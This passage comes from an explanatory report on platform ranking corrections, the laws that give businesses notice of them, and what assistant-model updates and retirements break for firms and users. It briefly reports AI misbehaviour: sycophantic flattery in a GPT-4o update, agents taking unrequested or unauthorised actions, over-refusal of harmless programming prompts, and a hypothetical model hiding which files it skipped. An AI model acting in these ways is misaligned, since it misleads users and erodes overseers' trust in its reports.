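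According to the Journal, Facebook's executives already expected trouble from conservative publishers and from politicians who took their side. The publishers therefore didn't have to organise a campaign against this particular change.

### Lawsuits and a boycott that failed

American courts have given little help to businesses that object to their rankings. In 2002 the Oklahoma company Search King began selling advertising links on websites at prices based on PageRank, Google's score for a page's importance. Search King's own score then fell sharply, and the company sued Google for interfering with its business. A federal court dismissed the case in 2003. It held that PageRank scores are opinions, which the US Constitution protects as speech, so Search King had no claim even if Google had lowered its score on purpose.

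KinderStart, a directory of websites for parents, sued Google in 2006 after losing, by its account, more than 70 percent of its visitors. It accused Google of monopolistic conduct and argued that a PageRank of zero was defamatory. A federal judge in California dismissed the case for good in 2007. Search King is a better example of a dispute over a correction, because it was selling the kind of links that could distort Google's results, while Google never publicly established what was wrong with KinderStart's site.

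Sellers on eBay tried to use their economic power instead. In January 2008 eBay announced that it would make sellers with poor customer ratings less prominent in search results. It would also stop sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, because some had used the threat of it to discourage honest reviews. Both changes addressed real faults, but eBay raised its commission on many sales at the same time. Sellers called a week-long boycott in February, but eBay went ahead with the changes.

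A boycott of a marketplace is hard to sustain because the sellers who don't join gain sales. Suppose 100 eBay sellers share 1,000 sales a week equally, and 13 of them withdraw their goods for a week. If buyers purchase from the others instead, the 13 lose a week's income, each of the remaining 87 makes about 11.5 sales instead of 10, and eBay still collects its commission on all 1,000. The boycott hurts eBay only if many buyers leave too.

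In Japan, a dependent won at first but lost on appeal. Tabelog, the country's best-known restaurant review site, changed its scoring method in May 2019, which lowered the scores of chain restaurants. Hanryumura, which runs a Korean barbecue chain, sued Tabelog's owner, Kakaku.com. In June 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that Kakaku.com had abused its stronger bargaining position and ordered it to pay 38.4 million yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in January 2024. It accepted that the change had put the chain at a disadvantage but found no abuse because it considered the change reasonable.

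The appeal depended on whether the operator had a good reason for its change. The Commission never ruled on that question for Google's spam policy, because Google changed its enforcement first. An operator may therefore give up a sound correction to avoid the risk and expense of defending it.

### A fast reversal of a commercial change

Instagram's retreat in July 2022 is probably the most famous reversal of a feed change, though the change was meant to compete with TikTok, not to correct a fault. Instagram was testing a full-screen feed and showing more recommended posts from accounts people didn't follow. Users objected, a petition gathered hundreds of thousands of signatures, and Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared a post asking Instagram to go back to showing photos from friends. Within days, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said it would end the test and temporarily show fewer recommendations.

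This was much faster than the publishers' 16 months. Instagram was only testing the new design, so it was easy to end, and the objectors included people whose posts attracted much of its audience. Instagram also gave up little in the long run, because its parent company, Meta, still planned to increase recommendations across its apps and later did. A quick reversal after a protest may therefore only delay the change.

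### Which objections worked?

| Change | Aim | Objectors | Route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's site reputation policy, 2024–2026 | Stop sites from renting out their rankings | News publishers, ActMeraki | Complaints to the European Commission | Penalties ended for searches in the EEA; guidance softened worldwide |
| Google's display of hotels, flights and shopping, 2024–2026 | Stop Google from favouring its own services | Hotels and airlines, against comparison sites | Lobbying the European Commission | Comparison sites gained the top positions |
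| Facebook's feed, 2017 | Show less political news | Facebook's policy executives, worried about conservative publishers | Internal pressure | Redesigned before launch |
| Search King's PageRank, 2002 | Disputed; the firm sold links priced by PageRank | Search King | US federal court | Case dismissed in 2003 |
| KinderStart's ranking, 2005 | Never established | KinderStart | US federal court | Case dismissed in 2007 |
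| eBay's seller rules, 2008 | Improve service and feedback, but also change fees | Sellers | One-week boycott | eBay went ahead |
| Tabelog's scores, 2019 | Adjust the scores of chain restaurants | Hanryumura | Japanese courts | Won in 2022, lost on appeal in 2024 |
| Instagram's feed, 2022 | Compete with TikTok (commercial) | Users and celebrities | Public protest | Test ended, but recommendations later grew |

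The objectors who succeeded had access to someone who could make the change damaging to the operator. For the publishers and comparison sites, this was a regulator that could impose very large fines. At Facebook, it was executives who expected a political fight. Search King, KinderStart and the eBay sellers could threaten only a lawsuit that the law didn't support or a loss of sales that would mainly hurt themselves.

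Dependents also succeeded more easily when the operator could make a limited concession. Google could drop its penalties in Europe and keep them elsewhere, and Instagram could end a test. But Hanryumura sought damages over a scoring method that Tabelog applied to every restaurant on its site, so a final defeat for Tabelog would have invited claims from other chains.

Having a justified complaint helped dependents less consistently. The publishers had a good complaint about the November 2024 version of Google's rule, but the concession also protected people who abused their rankings. Hotels and airlines had a plausible complaint about intermediaries and lost. KinderStart may have had a good site, but neither Google nor the court had to decide that.

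These eight cases can't show how often dependents succeed, because people remember the dramatic ones. Suppose dependents publicly oppose 200 corrections and get ten weakened, and reporters cover all ten successes but only ten of the 190 failures. Readers would think half of all campaigns succeed, when only 5 percent do. Operators also quietly weaken some corrections before launch, as Facebook did, which makes dependents look less influential than they are. If there are 30 of these, opposition has affected 40 of 230 corrections, or 17 percent, and most of those 40 never reach the press.

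## What legal rights over ranking changes do dependents have?

News publishers could take Google's spam rule to the European Commission because the EU already had a law on how the largest platforms treat businesses. Since 2019 the EU, Japan, Australia and the UK have all made standing rules in response to complaints about platforms. Depending on the country, the rules may require the operator to give businesses notice of a ranking change, an explanation or a way to appeal, or may limit what the operator can change. Notice delays a corrective update, and an explanation can help people game it. An appeal can fix a mistake about one site without undoing the correction for the rest, but a limit can stop the correction altogether.

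### The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation

The European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), known as the Platform-to-Business Regulation, out of concern that platforms had enough bargaining power to treat dependent businesses unfairly and that some businesses didn't complain because they feared retaliation.

Businesses that have a contract with the platform, such as sellers on a marketplace, have the strongest rights. The platform must describe the main parameters behind its ranking in its terms and conditions, and explain why they matter more than others. It must give at least 15 days' notice before it changes those terms, or longer if sellers need more time to adapt, and sellers can cancel their contracts. A change to the terms made without this notice is void.

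A website has no such contract with a search engine, so its owner has far fewer rights. The search engine must publish its main parameters and their relative importance and keep the description up to date, but it doesn't have to warn anyone before changing them.

If the plumbing marketplace corrected its ranking by changing the weights on quick replies and complaint-free jobs from 3 and 2 to 1 and 4, it would reverse which matters more, so it would probably have to rewrite its terms and wait 15 days. Changing the weights to 2.9 and 2.1 would leave the description accurate, so the marketplace could presumably do that without waiting. Even when notice is required, some plumbers would unknowingly lose part of it, because a business that lists a new service during the 15 days normally waives its right to the remainder.

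A platform can skip the notice to deal with "an unforeseen and imminent danger" from fraud, malware, spam or a security breach. A sudden wave of fake plumbers would qualify, but careless plumbers whom the marketplace has known about for a year probably wouldn't. A platform that wants to correct a long-standing fault would therefore probably have to wait out the notice period.

Demoting a single seller is quicker, because the platform can act immediately if it gives its reasons at the same time. The seller can then complain through a free procedure.

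The Commission has proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The articles on giving reasons and handling complaints would stay in force until the end of 2032, but those on ranking parameters and notice would not, according to Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands' *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*. The four governments oppose full repeal, and some have received a notable number of complaints about ranking. Repeal also faces a technical obstacle, because the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation to define services such as search engines (Göhsl, 2026, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*).

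On October 21, 2026, national governments agreed on their negotiating position for the package, but the European Parliament didn't yet have one (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Until the two agree on a text, the regulation stays in force.

### Limits under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids them to rank their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. Article 6(12) requires them to offer businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access to their app stores, search engines and social networks. Neither article sets a notice period for ranking changes.

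A genuine correction should usually comply with Article 6(5), provided the gatekeeper also applies it to its own pages. The outcome under Article 6(12) is harder to predict. When the Commission investigated Google's site reputation policy, it asked whether the demotions might restrict publishers' freedom "to conduct legitimate business, innovate and cooperate with third-party content providers", as SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) reported. A spam rule that treats everyone equally could still fail under Article 6(12) if it caught too many legitimate arrangements.

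Enforcement is powerful but slow. In its case about Google's own services, the European Commission fined Google, ordered it to stop the conduct, and provided for periodic penalties if it didn't comply. But the decision took almost 28 months, and a small comparison site could easily have closed by then.

### Australia's unused notice rule

Australia's rule came out of a dispute about money. The government wanted Google and Facebook to agree on a voluntary code with news companies, but the effort stalled, and then the pandemic cut the news companies' advertising income. The competition regulator began writing a mandatory code in April 2020, and its draft required 28 days' notice of significant algorithm changes, according to iTnews' *Google, Facebook asked to give insider access to algorithmic changes*.

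Google objected that news companies would get information no other website had and could use it to raise their own rankings. In January 2021 it threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, mainly because it didn't want to pay for links. Mel Silva, who ran Google in Australia, told a Senate committee that the company could accept giving publishers reasonable notice of significant changes they could act on.

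The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021) halved the notice period to 14 days. Platforms must give notice of a planned change if its main purpose is to alter how they distribute content and it is likely to have a significant effect on traffic to registered news businesses as a whole. The explanatory memorandum for the *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Bill* (2021) puts "significant" at roughly 20 percent. Reset Australia complained in its *Submission on Treasury Laws Amendment* that this figure appeared in the memorandum but not in the bill.

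Many corrections would fall outside this definition. If an update took half the traffic of ten weak news sites and gave it to ten better ones, their combined traffic wouldn't change and nobody would get notice. Facebook's demotion of engagement bait, which cut referrals to news sites by an estimated 14 percent, would also have fallen below the threshold. The memorandum also excludes routine maintenance and changes that machine learning designs and carries out almost entirely by itself. The second exclusion could cover more changes as operators automate more of their work.

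For a matter of urgent public interest, the platform can change rankings first and tell publishers within 48 hours. The memorandum's examples are an earthquake and a terrorist attack, so it isn't clear whether a surge in scam pages would count.

None of this applies to a platform until Australia's Treasurer designates it, and by the end of 2025 no Treasurer had designated one. The threat of designation still got publishers money. *News media bargaining code*, a page by the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, cites a December 2022 Treasury review that credited the code with more than 30 payment deals between news businesses and Google or Meta. But because no platform had been designated, the code produced no evidence about what advance notice does.

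### The UK's fair ranking requirement

The UK has the most detailed rule. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed it on Google's search engine on June 17, 2026, and Google has until December 17 to comply (CMA, *Fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026).

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to announce "actionable" changes at least 30 business days ahead. These are changes whose effects publishers can avoid or reduce by responding. The minimum is 15 business days for changes that may shift rankings significantly and that Google can explain, but that publishers can't do anything specific about.

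The CMA thinks the introduction of the site reputation policy would probably have been actionable. So would a recent policy against back button hijacking, in which a page interferes with the browser's back button. Google's adoption of BERT, a language model that helped it interpret searches, would probably have been in the 15-day group.

The UK rule is stricter than the EU's because it makes no exception to these periods for urgent spam or security fixes, but it places more limits on what Google has to reveal. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, Google must describe the aim of a change but not the proxy signals its software uses, and it can withhold anything that would help people manipulate results. For example, Google could announce that it will demote pages that hide the cost of a loan without revealing how it finds them. It can also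 test a change on a small share of searches before deciding to launch it.

After a ranking change, publishers can complain about its side effects on a market. They can't use this procedure to object to the change's purpose or to complain merely that a competitor now ranks higher. If at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days, Google must report the complaints to the CMA, which can then discuss remedies with Google. The CMA doesn't intend to challenge the aim of a change, so a correction should remain in place even if Google has to narrow it.

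The threshold favours large companies because the CMA counts each brand or site separately. A newspaper group with 50 local sites could reach it alone, but 49 independent shops together couldn't.

Publishers that receive a manual penalty should normally get a substantive answer to an appeal within 14 business days. The rule also addresses the fear of retaliation by barring Google from considering whether a publisher has exercised its legal rights against the company, bought advertisements or kept its content out of Google's AI features.

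Google greatly influenced the final text. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) shows that Google proposed the distinction between the two kinds of change, the shorter period for the second kind and a threshold of 50 complaints. Some businesses had wanted three to six months' notice of major changes.

### Japan's reliance on disclosure

Japan's Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms, in force since 2021, covers the largest online shopping malls, app stores and digital advertising services. Their operators must disclose the main factors that determine rankings, tell business users in advance about changes to terms, and report annually to the economy ministry, which publishes an assessment.

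The ministry can order a company to make the required disclosures, but the fine for disobeying is at most 1 million yen (less than $10,000). Most of the pressure comes from the public assessment and from the ministry's power to refer a case to the competition authority. The law leaves operators free to correct their rankings. It doesn't cover restaurant review sites, so a chain in Hanryumura's position would still have to rely on general competition law.

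### How the rules compare

| Rule | Minimum notice | Trigger | Exceptions for spam, security or safety | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | 15 days; none for search engines | Change to a platform's terms, including its main ranking parameters | Unforeseen and imminent danger from fraud, malware, spam or security breaches | Change to the terms is void; sellers can cancel or complain |
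| EU Digital Markets Act, Articles 6(5) and 6(12) | None | Self-preference or unfair conditions of access | None specific to spam | Fine of up to 10 percent of turnover; order to stop |
| Australia's bargaining code | 14 days | Planned change with an effect of roughly 20 percent on news traffic as a whole | Urgent public interest: notice within 48 hours afterwards | Fine; the change stands |
| UK fair ranking requirement | 30 or 15 business days | Actionable change, or significant change that Google can explain | No exception to the notice period; Google can withhold details that help manipulators | Complaints, talks with the CMA and possible enforcement |
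| Japan's platform transparency law | Advance notice, with the period set by ministry order | Change to a platform's terms | Disclosures that would harm consumers | Public assessment, order and small fine |

### Does advance notice do more good than harm?

The case for these rules is that operators are powerful, make mistakes and sometimes favour themselves. Advance notice helps most with mistakes. When Google tightened its site reputation policy without notice in November 2024, publishers that carefully edited their own coupon pages had no chance to explain why the rule would treat them unfairly. With six weeks' notice, they might have persuaded Google to fix the rule before it penalised anyone. Notice also gives honest businesses time to comply, as site owners did after Google announced its mobile-friendliness change in 2015.

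Google's main argument against long notice is that users suffer in the meantime, and it told the CMA that delays could expose people in the UK to more spam and malware. The search correction in the earlier example had a net benefit of $6 million a month, so waiting six weeks would cost about $8.4 million and waiting three weeks about $4.2 million. The longer notice would be worthwhile only if the extra three weeks saved businesses more than $4.2 million in rushed work and mistaken penalties.

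Manipulation could cost more than delay. If bad sites used the notice to disguise themselves and permanently reduced the correction's benefit by a quarter, or $1.5 million a month, the loss would exceed the cost of the six-week delay within six months of the launch. For a correction meant to last for years, what the operator reveals therefore matters more than how long it waits. The EU and UK rules both protect information that would help manipulators, which answers much of this objection. But these protections don't help if the announced aim is itself easy to fake, as meaningful conversation was on Facebook.

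There is little direct evidence on whether the benefits or the harms are larger. The CMA expects the benefits to be larger, and calculated that the UK requirement would cover its costs if it raised the value of Google's search engine by less than 0.01 percent. Google replied that the CMA had underestimated the costs and had too little evidence for the benefits. The CMA's decision does not quantify the harm from spam that stays up during the notice period. All three respondents who explicitly addressed whether the requirement was proportionate thought the benefits would outweigh the costs, but two of them, easyJet and the comparison site MoneySuperMarket, want good positions in Google's results.

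Google's behaviour suggests that notice is often harmless when publishers can fix the problem. It gave two months' warning of both the original site reputation policy and the policy against back button hijacking, and told the CMA that 30 business days was ample for simple changes. However, Google chose when to give those warnings, a choice the UK rule removes, and it may have picked cases in which waiting did little harm.

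The rule also applies only to results shown in the UK, so researchers can measure its effects. If Google launches a correction in Ireland six weeks before the UK, they can compare the two countries' results and estimate how much the delay harms users. But search consultants can make the same comparison. By watching which Irish pages fall in the rankings, they could work out some of the signals that Google is allowed to keep secret and prepare their British clients before the change arrives.

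## What does retraining an assistant model break for its business users?

Firms that use an assistant model through an API already get something like the notice that the UK now requires from Google. Operators usually announce a model's retirement months ahead, and a firm can stay on a fixed snapshot until the model is retired. But an operator can't tell each firm what the replacement will break, because that depends on what the firm has built.

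A travel agency, for example, might have a prompt that asks the model for a date, a price and a flight number. It might also have a parser (a small program that picks those items out of the answer) and 200 test questions. Its staff would have adjusted all three until they worked with one version of the model. If the next version writes "3 March" instead of "2027-03-03", a customer reading the answer won't mind, but the parser may fail.

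### Better on average, worse on some cases

Suppose the agency tries both versions on 1,000 requests. The old one gets 900 right and the new one gets 930 right. The new version correctly handles 70 requests that the old one got wrong, but it gets 40 wrong that the old one got right. Each of those 40 is called a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the open model Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

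They define the negative flip rate as

NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right)

which is 40/900 here, or 4.4 percent. The rate matters more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a chain of steps by itself. A ten-step workflow that used to succeed will still succeed only if none of its steps flips. If flips are independent, the chance of that is (860/900)¹⁰, or about 63 percent.

The new model is still better at ten-step workflows in general. Of 1,000 that the agency might try, 349 would succeed with the old model and 484 with the new one. But only 221 of the original 349 would still succeed. The agency put those 349 into service because they worked, so it notices when 128 of them fail. It never built the 263 workflows that would succeed only with the new model.

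Real flips are often correlated. If the new version changes how it writes every date, all the steps that pass on a date fail together. In the extreme case, where either every step in a workflow flips or none does, almost 96 percent of the old workflows still work. One repair to the parser may then fix most of the rest.

### How researchers have measured the losses

Search researchers had noticed by 2012 that a better average can hide losses on individual queries, according to *RAGFlip* (2026), which studies upgrades to the software that finds documents for a model. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues applied a similar idea to people working with AI. Someone who has learned when to trust a system can do worse with a more accurate successor that makes different mistakes. In 2021 Yan and colleagues studied negative flips in image recognition, and Xie and colleagues extended the idea to language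 models.

The best-known early figures on ChatGPT come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts their finding that the share of code GPT-4 wrote that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent. The June version also made more formatting mistakes, so the drop doesn't mean GPT-4 had become that much worse at programming.

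Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each question 50 times because a model's answers can vary. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

GPT-5.5 scored 53.0 percent on olympiad mathematics, up from 45.7 percent for GPT-5.4, but it did reliably worse on 6 percent of the problems. In the six comparisons where average accuracy rose, the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4 and 8.3 percent of questions. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, they found essentially no such changes, so chance is not a plausible explanation. They chose tests on which the models still made many mistakes, so a firm with easier tasks should expect fewer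 losses.

GPT-5.6 Sol's answers differed from GPT-5.5's more in format than in substance. It scored 3.9 points lower on a test of following exact instructions, but the gap shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in formatting. A firm with a strict parser would see the full 3.9-point drop, even though the answers would be almost as useful to a person reading them.

Firms can easily miss regressions like these. Xu and Wu found 202 cases that reliably got worse, but asking each question only once per version would have shown a right answer turning wrong in just 87 of them. Firms also can't rely on rechecking only the cases on which the old model was unsure. Sheng and Lu found that low confidence helped predict flips on multiple-choice questions but was a much weaker guide on programming tasks.

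### What does safety training change?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training. A new release usually combines it with new data and new abilities, and outsiders can't test the same release without the safety training. The studies can still show whether newer models have the side effects that businesses fear.

One fear is that a safer model will refuse harmless requests. Xu and Wu found almost no sign of this. No model refused more than five times in 15,000 answers on the instruction test, and none refused on the other two tests. But their questions were not sensitive, and a firm working in medicine or computer security might see more refusals. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 programming prompts on several Claude models by hand. Given a prompt with missing data, Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the structured output they had asked for, but three newer models returned it empty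 because of security concerns. They ran each prompt only three to five times, which is enough to show that such refusals happen but not to estimate how often.

Training a model to admit that it doesn't know something can also make it withhold correct answers. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. After the training, it declines to answer 80 of those 100, but also 30 that it used to get right. Most firms would welcome the drop from 100 wrong answers to 20, but the 30 lost correct answers are negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) proposes limiting this loss by leaving the answering model unchanged and adding a veto that can only replace an answer with "I don't know". The veto's threshold depends on how many correct answers it would remove in a separate test.

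A newer model can decline to answer less often than the old one on some questions and more often on others. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the customer-service software company Verint looked for a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku. On the company's own questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 said "I don't know" 4 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the old model. On a public test, it did so 8 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for the old model. The newer model gave more correct answers on both.

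Tone matters to businesses too. Verint rejects stock phrases such as "according to my sources". Letting one candidate model reason before answering raised the share of answers with such phrases from 2.1 to 7.5 percent. That change was unrelated to safety, but it shows how easily tone can shift. Training against sycophancy changes tone on purpose, and a firm that sells an encouraging tutor might dislike the result. People attached to a model may mind much more, as Wu's study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o shows.

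Newer models may also do more than anyone asked. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared GPT-5.5 with versions of GPT-5.6 on the same 711 business workflows. Every version of GPT-5.6 scored lower than the matching GPT-5.5. Among the workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two thirds of the failures came from unneeded actions, such as creating duplicate records, or from writing a wrong value. Toloka promotes its own model rankings, so it has an interest in finding problems that public tests miss.

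A safety correction could help businesses. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. A workflow that relied on the model acting without permission might now stall, but its owner might be glad to learn what the model had been doing.

A correction like this could also introduce a new fault. For example, a model might learn not to open files without permission, but not tell users which ones it skipped. A sales report could then look complete while missing a region.

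Firms can also undo safety training without meaning to. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved as well as one trained only on correct advice, even if three quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Firms often switch reasoning off to save time and money, so they need to test the model in the setting they will use.

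### Can an update keep the old successes?

Operators can try to prevent negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes a method from Xie and colleagues, which looks for the model settings θ that

minimise L(θ), subject to NFR(θ) ≤ ε

Here L(θ) is the model's average error on its training examples and ε is the highest flip rate the operator will accept. Because this is hard to solve directly, they minimise a simpler sum instead:

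L(θ) + λD(θ)

D(θ) measures how far the new model's answers depart from the old model's, and λ sets the penalty for departing. A higher λ should reduce flips, but it also leaves less room for improvement. Other researchers have averaged the weights of the old and new models, or trained an adapter to make the new version more compatible with the old one.

These methods have drawbacks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that when an image classifier learns new categories, protecting its performance on the old ones can make it worse at the new ones. If a corrective update is meant to stop a model from flattering its users, penalising every departure from the old model's answers may also preserve some of the flattery. To avoid this, the operator would need to apply the penalty only where it has good evidence that the old answer was right.

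An operator can also keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 percent of requests. In their best example, a pair of Google's Gemma models on programming problems, it repaired 29 percent of the negative flips (requests that the old model got right and the new one got wrong) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In other cases the gain was small or absent, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The operator also has to keep the old model running, so this method is unsuitable if it wants to withdraw that model for safety reasons.

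### Snapshots, aliases and shutdowns

An API customer can usually request a model by a dated snapshot name or by an alias, a general name that the operator can point to a newer version. Customers who use an alias receive corrections automatically, including any that break their software. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

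Even a snapshot's behavior may change over time. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same experiment on an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A strong effect in May was absent from all eight runs in June. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update by OpenAI, but it has no direct evidence of one. Changes in the software that runs a model can also alter its answers. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

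A firm that stays on a snapshot also keeps the model's faults until the operator retires that snapshot, which raises the question of whether operators should limit pinning. When the operator does retire it, the firm gets the correction together with every other difference between the old model and the new one.

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI withdrew 17 model names from its API at once, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and six kinds of fine-tuned model, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). OpenAI had given six months' notice. On January 14, 2027, it will withdraw the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions with three months' notice. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period, and that its last weeks fall over Christmas and New Year.

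The recommended replacement for all four is GPT-6 Luna, which costs less per token (the small pieces of text that operators charge for). But Luna reasons by default, which uses more tokens, takes longer and can break older software that lets the model call other programs. If the price per token halves but the model uses three times as many tokens, the bill rises by 50 percent.

Replacements keep changing too. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to firms leaving GPT-5. By November, it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI advised firms with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, which shut down in October, to move to GPT-5.4 nano. OpenAI will shut that model down on April 1, 2027, so a firm that followed the advice will have to move again about five months later.

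Firms with fine-tuned models have the fewest options, because OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. One customer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning had been wasted, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, plans to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027. But new customers had to start fine-tuning there by March 2026, months before OpenAI announced the January shutdown.

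### What does it cost to move?

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models. An estimated 82 percent came after the shutdown date, though the software hadn't always failed by then. In a sample that two people read closely, 40 percent of the late changes were repairs to a working product, while 45 percent looked like planned changes and didn't mention a failure. Some failures were hard to spot, as when an app for identifying breeds began to answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

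| Developer | Notice for generally available models | Estimated share of moves made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, with an exception for safety or compliance | 66% |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 89% |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date, which can move | 64% |

Longer notice seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants, only 13 percent of the changes came late, compared with 79 and 97 percent for two OpenAI models with about six months' notice. But leaving the API also meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged firms to plan ahead.

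The work depends on what a firm has built. The median change added six lines of code for software that only sent prompts to a model, 63 for agents and 693 for software with a fine-tuned model, although Kim found only 62 cases of the last kind. Lines of code don't measure the time spent on testing, and fewer than one change in 20 mentioned a set of tests. Only 8 percent of the changes that named a new model switched to another company's model. Operators therefore seem to lose few customers when they retire a model, at least among the open-source projects that Kim studied.

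Verint was an exception, and its move went well. The company needed a new model for a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month and tested 11 candidates. It rejected two of OpenAI's open models because they couldn't consistently produce the format its software required. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until engineers added examples to the prompt. Otherwise the old prompt worked well, and rewriting it, by hand or automatically, didn't clearly improve results on the new model they tested. Verint chose Qwen3-32B and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and expects equal or better answers at a lower cost. The company sells more than a dozen products that use language models and has faced a move like this about once a year.

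Firms have published more about how long these moves take than about what they cost. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move. Later moves took a couple of weeks each, after Tursio had built a standard set of tests and a guide to rewriting prompts. If the work occupies two engineers who each cost $15,000 a month, the first move costs $60,000 and later ones about $15,000 each.

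## How did users react when assistants were changed for safety reasons?

A firm that has to change models can measure the work in engineers' hours, but someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening may feel that an update has taken away a friend, and testing can't fix that. Users like this were at the centre of the protests over the companion app Replika in 2023 and over GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026.

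### Replika removes erotic roleplay

People use Replika to create an AI companion and talk to it as a friend, partner or spouse. Its maker, Luka, charged $19.99 a month for extra features, including erotic roleplay with the companion. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

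*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Luka then tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide, including adults. Companions that used to answer sexual messages in kind now replied, "let's change the subject." Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. On Reddit they wrote about heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1, but not newer customers, return to the old version.

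The regulator had identified a serious fault, and fixing it would benefit minors. But Luka's change went well beyond that fault. Because the app couldn't keep children away from a feature, adults who had paid for it lost it too. If the new age checks worked, restoring the feature for existing adult users undid little of the correction.

For the first of five studies, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 101 people from Reddit forums about Replika and asked how close they felt to their companion, to various people and to other products. Active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. In the second study, users expected to mourn losing their Replika more than losing any other technology.

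The third study compared Reddit posts from before and after the update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts related to mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. The timing is good evidence that the update distressed some users, but the figures don't show how many, because they measure posts rather than users, and contented users had less reason to post. De Freitas and colleagues don't claim that their samples represent the general population.

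De Freitas and colleagues attribute users' grief to a feeling that the companion was no longer the same one. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memory. If users judge companions the same way, they may tolerate large changes in what a companion can do but object to a small change in how it treats them. De Freitas and colleagues expected that an option to restore the old companion would reduce the grief, because users with that option may never feel they have lost anyone.

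### The flattering update of April 2025

Users of GPT-4o first protested against the model's flattery. The update that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users discovered it from the answers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes growing concern about the flattery among users, AI experts and former executives.

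The rollback began three days later and met little resistance. Hardly anyone had had time to get used to the flattering version, and the rollback returned people to a model they already knew. A correction made months later has neither advantage.

### Why would users prefer the fault?

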